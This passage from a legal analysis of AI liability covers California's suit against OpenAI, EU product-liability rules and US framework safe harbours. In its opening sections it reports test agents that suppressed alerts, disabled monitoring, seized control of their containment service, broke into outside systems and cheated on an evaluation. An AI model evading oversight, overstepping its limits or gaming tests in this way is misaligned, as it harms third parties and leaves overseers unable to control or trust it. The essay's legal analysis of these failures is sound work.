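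These are substantial improvements, but monitoring can fail too. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to California's complaint (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

### California's complaint

California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026 under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a whole community shares. In its nuisance claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

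It also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, the defendants would owe $5 billion.

The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be destructive and deceptive, yet removed their protections and tested them in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape, failed to follow its own policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to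 losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these.

The state and OpenAI disagree about how the company found out. The state says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days after the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the discovery to an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach by an unknown intruder. In both accounts, the agents had escaped more than a week before OpenAI found out.

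Under the standard of care in the complaint's introduction, OpenAI should have had "the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Rob Bonta, the attorney general, put it more simply in a statement quoted in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026): "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." Both versions judge the safeguards by the danger, not by what other laboratories do or what technology allows. If the court accepts this standard, proof that nobody had better safeguards would not be a complete defence.

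The defence would help even less against the claim that OpenAI misled the public. If a company promises constant oversight and does not provide it, the promise is false even if no competitor provides it either. The defence could help more against the nuisance claim, because California courts ask whether an interference is unreasonable and weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct. OpenAI could point out that developers need to know what a model can do before they can design safeguards for it.

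OpenAI's known reply is a press statement from its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, who told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also cited reports OpenAI had published and safeguards it had strengthened. Defendants in California normally have 30 days after being served to respond in court, so OpenAI's answer may not have been due by early December.

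### What a state-of-the-art argument would have to show

OpenAI has not argued that its containment was the best available. If it did, it would first need evidence that comparable laboratories isolated their tests no better.

There is plenty of evidence that other AI companies had similar failures. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI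 companies by late July, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

A court may treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, so these incidents could help OpenAI show that it was not unusually careless. But they don't show that better isolation was impossible. Anthropic's configuration error, for example, was avoidable. Escapes that OpenAI knew about before July would also have made the next one easier to foresee. The company's press statement has the same weakness, because it is hard to call a danger unforeseeable when every major laboratory has identified it.

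Following industry custom also does not help a defendant when the claimant objects to the custom itself. Four days before California sued, several non-profit groups filed Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. It lists incidents at more than one company, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If each defendant answered that the others were no safer, those answers would support the groups' case.

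The next issue is whether a better measure was available at a reasonable cost. OpenAI's own report suggests at least three:

- **Monitoring.** OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring on its internal coding agents but had concentrated on those rather than on research. The reason for switching off filters does not apply to monitoring, because a monitor that only watches an agent does not lower its score. OpenAI could reply that its current monitor is better because the incident taught it what to look for. That may be true, but it does not explain why the earlier version was not watching these tests.
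- **Removing unsolved tasks.** No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the evaluation's creators had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Leaving them out would have been cheap and might have prevented much of the cheating. However, a task that nobody has solved may still be solvable, and without the hardest tasks the evaluation would reveal less about the strongest models.
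- **Waiting.** OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, two days after it found that agents had taken over the package service. It could have kept the tests off until it had removed the service, as it did after 20 July. The cost would have been delay. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports OpenAI's statement that tighter security would slow its research.

California evidence law gives OpenAI some protection here. A claimant cannot use precautions that a company took after an accident to prove its negligence, since companies might otherwise hesitate to take them. But a court may admit the same evidence for other purposes, such as to rebut a claim that the precaution was not feasible. OpenAI could therefore lose some of this protection by arguing that no better precaution existed.

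Foreseeability depends on how specifically the court describes the risk. The agents used flaws that even the software's developer did not know about, so OpenAI could fairly say that it did not foresee this exact route. The general risk was much easier to foresee, because OpenAI had studied cheating by AI systems for a decade and knew by 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of the service meant to contain them. The argument that the risk was unforeseeable is reasonable for the first escape in May but weak for a test that OpenAI restarted on 7 July.

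The hypothetical provider would be in a better position under California law. It kept its filter on, and nothing in the facts suggests that it ignored warnings. A court deciding whether the provider acted reasonably would count the filter's quality in its favour. If the provider had advertised the model as safe from misuse, the state could still sue over that claim.

### The same facts under EU rules

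The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider places it on the market. This exemption probably covers the research model that did most of the damage, since OpenAI kept it for internal use. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from developing a model, but only if the Act applies to that model. A company could therefore run its most dangerous experiments on models it never plans to sell, and the Act's duties on systemic risk would not apply to those models.

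If OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.6 Sol on the EU market by July, the exclusion for testing before release no longer covered the model, even though the agents ran with fewer safeguards than customers' versions. One of these agents ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied a few rows of private data into a public dataset. Those actions would be enough for OpenAI's duties for this model to apply.

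The model behind one of the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July is a harder case. OpenAI says it belonged to the same family as its next commercial model, Astra, but was a distinct model with different later training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with its main training run and includes the provider's later development of it. If both models came from the same run, the Commission could argue that the internal one was a stage in Astra's development.

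The Code of Practice also complicates the question of fault. It requires testing to draw out a model's full capabilities, which is hardly possible with the model's safeguards on. OpenAI could cite this requirement as a good reason for disabling its filters, but it would not justify weak containment, because a test that draws out more of a dangerous model's capabilities needs stronger containment.

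Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI found evidence of the link to Hugging Face on 20 July, so its first report would have been due on 25 July under the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The code then calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

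OpenAI announced the incident on its website on 21 July, and a member of the European Parliament complained that Brussels had learned of it from a company blog. Publishing before reporting would not in itself put OpenAI in breach, because it still had four days to report. But the deadline has a weakness, because the time allowed runs only from when the company notices the incident. The intrusion ended on 13 July, so a report could have arrived 12 days later and still been on time.

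The report may have been due earlier, on 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, and the earlier deadline applies if that was already a serious breach involving a model that the Act covers. OpenAI could object that the damage was still confined to its own systems and that the Act did not cover the research model. Both objections are plausible, but a rule that accepts them leaves the regulator without a warning when it could be most useful.

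A fine for the July intrusion would be difficult in any case, because the Commission could not yet fine these providers and the AI Office's good-faith period for signatories had not ended. The timing would not prevent a fine if OpenAI was still breaching a continuing duty after 2 August, for example by not filing a required incident report.

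## US AI laws that reward following a recognised framework

California sued OpenAI under general laws on business practices and public nuisance, but several states also have statutes written specifically for AI. Colorado and Texas passed laws that protect companies that follow a recognised risk management framework. Both states chose the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, which published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups its advice under four headings: govern (deciding who is responsible for AI risks), map (identifying each system's risks), measure (measuring those risks) and manage (deciding what to do about them).

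A company relying on such a law has to show that it managed risk in the recommended way, not that its safeguards were the best available. Compliance with the recommended method is easier to prove, but it is weaker evidence that the safeguards were effective.

### Colorado's defence and its repeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers of AI systems, and the companies that used them, to take reasonable care to protect people from the risk of unlawful discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A company that met the act's detailed requirements gained a rebuttable presumption that it had taken such care. Even if it had broken the act, it could still escape liability through an affirmative defence.

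To use the defence, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An equivalent framework, or one the attorney general had designated, could replace these two. A company that followed NIST's framework perfectly but learned about the discrimination from a newspaper would therefore have had no defence. Both protections applied only when the attorney general enforced the act, so neither would have helped a company if a rejected job applicant sued under ordinary discrimination law.

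In August 2025 the legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to BABL AI's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024). In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May, before the act had taken effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the change to the lawsuit, pressure from industry and long-standing complaints that the act was too complex. Lisa Frizell, the Republican leader in the state senate, said the original act had driven some technology businesses away, according to CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle*.

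The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and contains neither the presumption nor the NIST defence. It also drops the duty of reasonable care, so a company has little left to prove by following a risk management framework. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable result within 30 days and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible. The act states twice that complying with it is not a defence under any other law.

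The new act repeals the 2024 act only from January 2027, so, read literally, the 2024 act applied from 30 June 2026. But a court order suspended enforcement of both acts, and it bars the attorney general from ever pursuing violations committed during the suspension. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, shortly before a hearing on the attorney general's proposed rules. No company has therefore needed the NIST defence. The framework could still be useful as ordinary evidence. In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), Goodwin expects businesses to keep using such frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care.

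### Texas's narrower defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* has been in force since 1 January 2026, but its NIST defence covers less than some lawyers first thought. The law mostly prohibits AI intended for harmful purposes. A company may not, for example, develop a system intended to encourage crime or self-harm, or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty for each violation that cannot be cured is between $80,000 and $200,000.

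Under the final text, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines or an internal review. The condition of substantial compliance with NIST's Generative AI Profile, a supplement to the main framework, applies only to the internal review. A company that finds the violation by attacking its own system therefore doesn't need to have followed a framework. The clause also doesn't protect a company that follows the profile but finds no violation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) listed substantial compliance with the profile as a separate safe harbour, which the final text does not support.

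Unlike Colorado's defence, the Texas clause does not mention curing the violation. As worded, it could let a company find a violation in testing, leave it uncorrected and still escape liability. A court would probably resist that reading, because knowingly carrying on starts to suggest that the company intends the result. Under a separate provision, the attorney general must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the company uses that time to fix the problem, document the fix and change its policies to prevent a repeat.

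Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", whether or not it followed any framework. The chapter's prohibitions on private companies depend on intent, so a presumption about care has very little effect.

The hypothetical provider would win in Texas without citing NIST, because it did not intend to encourage crime and the statute protects a defendant when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. The quality of the filter would matter only as evidence of the provider's intent. Neither Colorado act would apply, because both cover decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing rather than attacks on a hospital's network. The injured patients would have to rely on ordinary liability law in both states.

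### Promises as the legal standard

California took another approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), large developers of frontier models must write, implement, comply with and publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. They must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but they need not adopt any particular one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

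New York's RAISE Act also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to California's, which has no such ban. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Tracker. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law modelled on both acts, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

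Under these laws, whether having the best filter is a defence depends on what the company promised. If the hypothetical provider's framework promised monthly tests of the filter, and the provider missed two before the hospital attack, it would have broken California's act even if no better filter existed. If the framework promised only "the best available safeguards", the filter would be a complete defence, because the provider had chosen the state of the art as its own standard. If the framework promised to keep the risk below a stated level, it would not matter how the filter compared with others.

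Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague, as do signatories of the EU's Code of Practice. But signatories have to justify their criteria to the AI Office, while in California the main restraint is that frameworks are public. Customers and journalists can compare them, and an injured person can cite a weak one as evidence of carelessness.

Illinois law requires annual independent audits of the largest developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that the auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. This should make it easier to find out when a company breaks its commitments. But because the auditor checks compliance, a company that faithfully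 carries out an inadequate framework could pass.

### How California's certification bill lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 originally offered much stronger protection. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been an affirmative defence to all claims except those of intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) treated this as immunity, which was a fair description because a company would only have had to prove that it held a certificate on the day of the injury.

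A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill. They argued that AI changes too quickly for a traditional agency to keep up, and that independent experts could keep raising the standard while remaining accountable to government. They also argued that legal protection would give companies a reason to "comply with state-of-the-art requirements".

The committee mainly objected that a certificate would remove the reason to stay careful. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier. The attorney general would have had to designate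 at least one certifier and could not have changed that certifier's plan for assessing products.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, added that a company can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard. The shield would therefore matter most when the standard was poor or the company had been careless in a way the certifier missed. Supporters could fairly reply that certainty is valuable in itself, because a developer cannot know before a trial what the court will consider reasonable. But the original bill would have provided that certainty by taking away injured people's claims.

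In response, the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care. A claimant could have overcome this presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, which a competent expert witness could often supply.

By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state commission that would write voluntary safety standards. The more advanced standard would have covered results rather than process, namely whether a system had reached a level of risk appropriate to its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the severity of possible harm. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that a seven-person commission could not have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI.

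The legislature dropped the commission and the advanced standard before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) instead gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, known as independent verification organisations. No company has to hire one. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. This condition removes the most direct conflict of interest, but an auditor may still have an incentive to please the company to win repeat business.

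A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The software industry association BSA opposed SB 813 throughout, arguing that a state scheme was premature and did not do enough to ensure auditors were competent.

In the hospital case, a certificate would have defeated the patients' claims under the original bill. Because the wording changed before the law was signed, the patients can now answer a favourable audit by showing, for instance, that the auditor tested the filter only against well-known attacks.

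### Other proposals to limit liability

The idea of officially approved AI auditors has spread beyond California. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that Virginia enacted a law on independent verification organisations in April 2026. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would create a licence for them. Other bills would have protected developers in return for disclosure, without outside assessment.

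Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the federal RISE Act in June 2025. It would give developers immunity for errors their products make when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses them to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish the model's design specifications and document its known limitations and failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or fraud. Lummis argued that professionals could then make informed choices about their tools, and that they would stay responsible for their own advice. That works reasonably well when a doctor can catch an error by checking the answer, but badly when the error is subtle and no published document would help the doctor notice it. The bill also sets no minimum level of accuracy. Congress has not passed it, and it would not cover the hospital attack because the attacker was not a professional serving a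 client.

Wired reported in April 2026 that an Illinois bill, SB 3444, would shield frontier developers from liability for critical harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed it because it would weaken developers' accountability. On the reported terms, a developer could be liable if its carelessness injured 20 patients but would be immune if it injured 2,000. Damages too large for any company to pay or insure may justify a cap, but a cap would still leave the developer liable for part of them. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which requires annual audits.

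Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that, under the draft, large frontier developers would have to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied and whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit. The committee's summary mentions referrals to the attorney general for enforcement but no immunity. In September, Newsom and OpenAI were still calling on Congress to pass national rules.

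| Law or bill | What the company must do | What it gains | Who must prove it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Find and cure the violation; follow NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent | A full defence against the attorney general | The company | Repeal takes effect on 1 January 2027; no enforcement |
| Texas HB 149 | Find the violation; follow NIST's profile or an equivalent if relying on internal review | A full defence against the attorney general | Not stated; probably the company | In force |
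| California SB 53 | Publish and follow its own framework | No special protection against injury claims | The attorney general must prove a breach | In force |
| California SB 813, first version | Obtain a certificate from a private body | A full defence to injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct | The company | Abandoned |
| California SB 813, as signed | Undergo a voluntary audit | Evidence that a court weighs with the rest | Burden of proof unchanged | Signed; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
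| Federal RISE Act | Publish specifications and known failures | Immunity for errors in professional use | Probably the company | Not enacted |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Publish safety reports; avoid intentional or reckless harm | Protection from liability for the largest disasters | Unclear from press reports | Illinois enacted a different bill |

### Why following a framework proves little about safety

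NIST's framework sets out how a company can organise its decisions about risk but leaves those decisions to the company. It explicitly does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. NIST wrote it for every kind of AI system, from film recommendations to medical diagnosis, and no single limit would suit them all. Leaving the limit open is sensible in voluntary guidance but causes problems when a legislature uses the guidance to decide who is liable.

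Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and each faces 20,000 serious attempts at misuse a year. Both appoint a responsible executive, list the ways people could misuse the model, measure how often attackers get past the filter and record what they decide to do. The first company tolerates one success in 100 attempts and should expect 200 a year, while the second tolerates one in 10,000 and should expect two. Both can present the same kinds of document as proof that they followed the framework, even though the first company's filter lets through 100 times as many attacks.

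The framework has one substantive limit, which advises companies to stop developing or deploying a system that presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until they can manage those risks sufficiently. A regulator could cite this passage against a company that had documented a catastrophic risk and released the model anyway. But the company is the first to judge which risks are unacceptable, as it is under the EU code.

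"Substantial compliance" with NIST's framework is also hard to define and prove, because each organisation chooses which of its outcomes and suggested actions to adopt, and NIST does not certify anybody. Compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 is easier to prove because outside bodies certify it, but the certificate covers the company's management system, not the safety of a particular model.

Colorado and Texas both referred to the latest version of a NIST document. This keeps the law up to date without new legislation, but it also lets a federal agency change the terms of a state defence. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's framework. Colorado's defence concerned discrimination, so if it had survived, a federal revision could have reduced what companies had to do about discrimination to qualify for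 it.

A process framework can still be useful in court. A company that follows one properly has to measure its risks, and a court would need those measurements to tell the two companies apart. The first company's records would show that it expected 200 successful attacks a year and accepted them. If a court can weigh such records with the other evidence, as under SB 813 in its final form, the framework helps to establish whether the company took care. A rule that ends the case once the company produces its paperwork would keep the court from using those records.

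### The case for drawing in small companies

The better argument for these defences is that they can encourage risk management in companies that would otherwise do none. A firm of 20 people selling recruitment software may have no safety staff and no idea where to begin. A recognised framework gives it a list of tasks, and legal protection gives it a reason to spend money on them. Even a framework that sets no risk limit might lead the firm to test for discrimination it would never have looked for. Several of these provisions drew on state data-breach laws, which use the same incentive.

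The strength of this incentive depends on how much a firm expects to lose without the defence. If following the framework costs a firm $40,000 a year and an enforcement action would cost it $500,000, a defence that always succeeded would save it money only if the chance of an action were above 8% a year. Few small firms face a risk that high, because a state attorney general has many other duties. The Texas law weakens the incentive further, because a firm can do nothing until it receives the attorney general's letter and still escape a penalty by curing the violation within 60 days.

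The defence in Colorado's 2024 act was also poorly designed for small companies. The act excused many companies with fewer than 50 employees from running a risk management programme if they used a system as intended and did not train it on their own data. To qualify for the defence, however, such a company would have had to follow both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, which was far more work than the act otherwise required of it.

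The largest developers don't need this encouragement, because SB 53 already requires them to have a framework and the public watches how they use it. A defence would mostly reward them for work they would do anyway. If the aim is to bring in small firms, a legislature could limit the benefit to them and offer a reduced penalty instead of a complete defence. Colorado and Texas at least limited the benefit to state enforcement, so a company could gain from it without taking compensation away from anyone it had injured.

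## Product liability: the defence that the danger could not have been known or avoided

If the injured patients sue under product liability law, the provider's argument that no better filter existed could mean either that nobody could have discovered the weakness the attacker used, or that everyone knew filters had weaknesses but nobody could build a better one. Lawyers call both arguments a "state-of-the-art defence", but their legal effects differ. European law has an express defence only for defects that nobody could have discovered. American courts also give weight to whether a safer design was feasible, usually when deciding whether the product was defective.

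### The European defence for undiscoverable defects

Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, an injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but need not prove that the producer was careless. The producer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* traces this "development-risk defence" to the thalidomide scandal, in which a drug sold in Germany from 1957 caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 proposal would have made producers liable even for undiscoverable defects, but the European Parliament later proposed exempting such defects. The final directive included the defence but let member states remove it.

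The leading judgment on how much a producer must prove is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). British law allowed the defence if a producer of similar products could not have been "expected to have discovered the defect". The European Commission argued that this wording turned strict liability, which does not depend on fault, into liability for negligence. The Commission lost, partly because it could not cite any British judgment that had read the law that way. But the court held that the directive's test includes the most advanced knowledge in existence, whether or not the producer had it, so the practices and safety standards of the producer's industry do not decide the matter.

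The court added one limit, that the knowledge must have been accessible. According to the legal news site Mondaq, the court's Advocate General contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with similar research that a scholar in Manchuria had published in a local Chinese-language journal. Izquierdo Grau thinks translation software and AI now make it harder to plead ignorance of such work. A weakness known only inside a competitor's laboratory is probably still inaccessible, but the judgment left the details of accessibility to national courts.

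The provider must also prove that the defect was undiscoverable, which is harder than proving that nobody had discovered it. If a known method of automated testing would have found the attacker's wording, the defence fails even if nobody had run the test.

The defence is even less useful against a danger that was known but unavoidable. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify which. The High Court held that the defence does not cover a known risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular bag. The hypothetical provider is in a similar position, because it knew that some attacks would get through and did not know only the exact wording of this one.

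A Dutch court had reached a different result in 1999, accepting the defence for blood containing HIV that no available test could detect. The English approach fits the directive better, because its wording refers only to discovering a defect. But a provider could argue that vulnerability to an entirely new kind of attack is a separate defect from the general unreliability of filters.

### The directive that applies from 9 December 2026

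*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. Its original wording covered only products launched after 9 December, while the old directive covered only those launched before, so neither applied to a product launched on that date. A correction in May 2026 closed the gap. If the invented provider released its model in October 2026, the old directive still applies, and the patients would first have to argue that software is a product.

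The new directive expressly includes software. A recital in the version prepared for signature, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), adds that this covers AI systems used through the cloud, whose developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Information, such as the content of an e-book, is not a product, so the provider might argue that its model merely gave the attacker information. That argument would be plausible if the model had written an essay on hospital networks, but it is weak if the model carried out the break-in.

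A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7(3), the existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect, so a provider with the second-best filter is not automatically liable. No corresponding rule protects a product merely because it is the best available. The filter's quality would still be relevant, because what the public is entitled to expect depends partly on what is possible. But a court could find that hospital patients are entitled to expect more safety than the best filter provides.

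Once the patients prove a defect, Article 11(1) gives companies seven grounds for escaping liability. The company must prove whichever one it relies on.

| Ground | What the company must prove | In the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Never marketed | It did not place the product on the market or put it into service | Fails, because the provider released the model in Europe |
| (b) Never distributed | As a distributor, it did not make the product available | Irrelevant to a manufacturer |
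| (c) Later defect | The defect probably arose after release | Largely unavailable for software the provider can still update |
| (d) Legal compulsion | Compliance with a legal requirement caused the defect | Fails, because no law prescribed this filter |
| (e) Undiscoverable defect | Objective scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect | Depends on how the court describes the defect |
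| (f) Component | The defect is due to the design or instructions of the company that built the component into its product | Possible only if the attacker used another company's product built on the model |
| (g) Modification | The defect is in a part that the company modifying the product did not change | Irrelevant to the original provider |

The Code of Practice does not help with ground (d), because signatories choose their own mitigations.

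Grounds (c) and (e) depend on how long the manufacturer controls the product, and it keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. A provider that hosts its own model can change it at any time, so it remains in control throughout the model's life. Under Article 11(2), it therefore cannot use ground (c) for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. This restriction does not apply to ground (e), so a provider that failed to issue an update can still argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness.

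However, continuing control lengthens the period for which the provider must prove this. Suppose again that researchers publish the attacker's method three months after the release, and the attack comes two months later. The publication comes too late to affect the defence under the 1985 directive. Under the new directive, the defect became discoverable while the provider still controlled the model, so the defence probably fails, even if two months is too short to build a better filter.

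The provider could reply from the text that Article 11 refers to knowledge at the time of release "or during the period" of control, so proving the defence for either time is enough. But the recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, and if companies could always choose the release date, the legislature would have gained nothing by adding the later period.

### National exceptions and unpredictable AI

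Member states can also remove the defence. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products, while Spain did so for food and medicines. Article 18 of the new directive lets countries keep existing exceptions if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New exceptions must be limited to specific categories of product, serve a public interest and be proportionate. A government must also wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion before introducing one. If a country removed the defence for AI systems, the same model could therefore be covered by the defence in a neighbouring country but not there.

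Izquierdo Grau, writing while the directive was still in draft, expected such differences. He argued that the defence should be abolished or read very narrowly for AI, because manufacturers know that these products can behave unpredictably, so the risk is not unknown. The European Parliament and Council took a similar view in a recital, under which a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. Other scholars whom Izquierdo Grau cites expect the defence to play a key role for self-driving cars, although they acknowledge its requirements are very high.

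His argument is convincing for familiar failures, such as a chatbot that invents a drug dose. It is less convincing for a kind of failure that no research has described, because the defence exists for companies that know something could go wrong but don't know what to test for.

### What the patients would have to prove in Europe

Without access to the provider's records, the patients might lose before the court considered any defence. Under Article 9, once they present a plausible claim, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, such as its pre-release comparison of filters. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the patients show that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. They would not have to explain how the model works to show this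 difficulty. The provider may rebut each presumption.

A product is also presumed defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The patients could argue that Article 55 of the AI Act is such a rule, though no court has yet decided this. A breach of the voluntary Code of Practice would not be enough by itself. The presumption cannot rest on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems until they apply, so by postponing them the EU also postponed this help for injured people.

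*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts untraceably cannot currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. If that is still true when the requirements take effect, the presumption of defectiveness could make it fairly easy for people injured by such agents to establish a defect. Compliance creates no matching presumption of safety, so a provider that met every requirement of the Act could offer its compliance only as one of the circumstances for the court to consider.

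If the model was defective and caused the injuries, the provider would have to pay the patients in full, even if the attacker and the hospital's weak network security also contributed. It could then try to recover money from others. Compensation would cover the patients' injuries but not the hospital's equipment, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. The copying of medical records comes under data protection law instead.

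A company that wins on the development-risk defence may still face a claim based on fault. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, Advocate General Laila Medina advised in June 2025 that the 1985 directive allows such claims alongside claims under the directive itself. She gave the example of a producer that keeps a product on the market after learning that it is unsafe. Her opinion did not bind the judges, but the new directive also leaves national claims on other grounds unaffected.

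### Industry custom in American negligence law

An American negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so industry practice carries more weight than under the European directive. The best-known limit on that weight comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), decided by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York. In March 1928 two tugs towing coal barges met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Their radios were not working, so their captains missed the forecasts. Four other tows had heard a forecast and taken shelter, though it was milder than the last one the two tugs missed.

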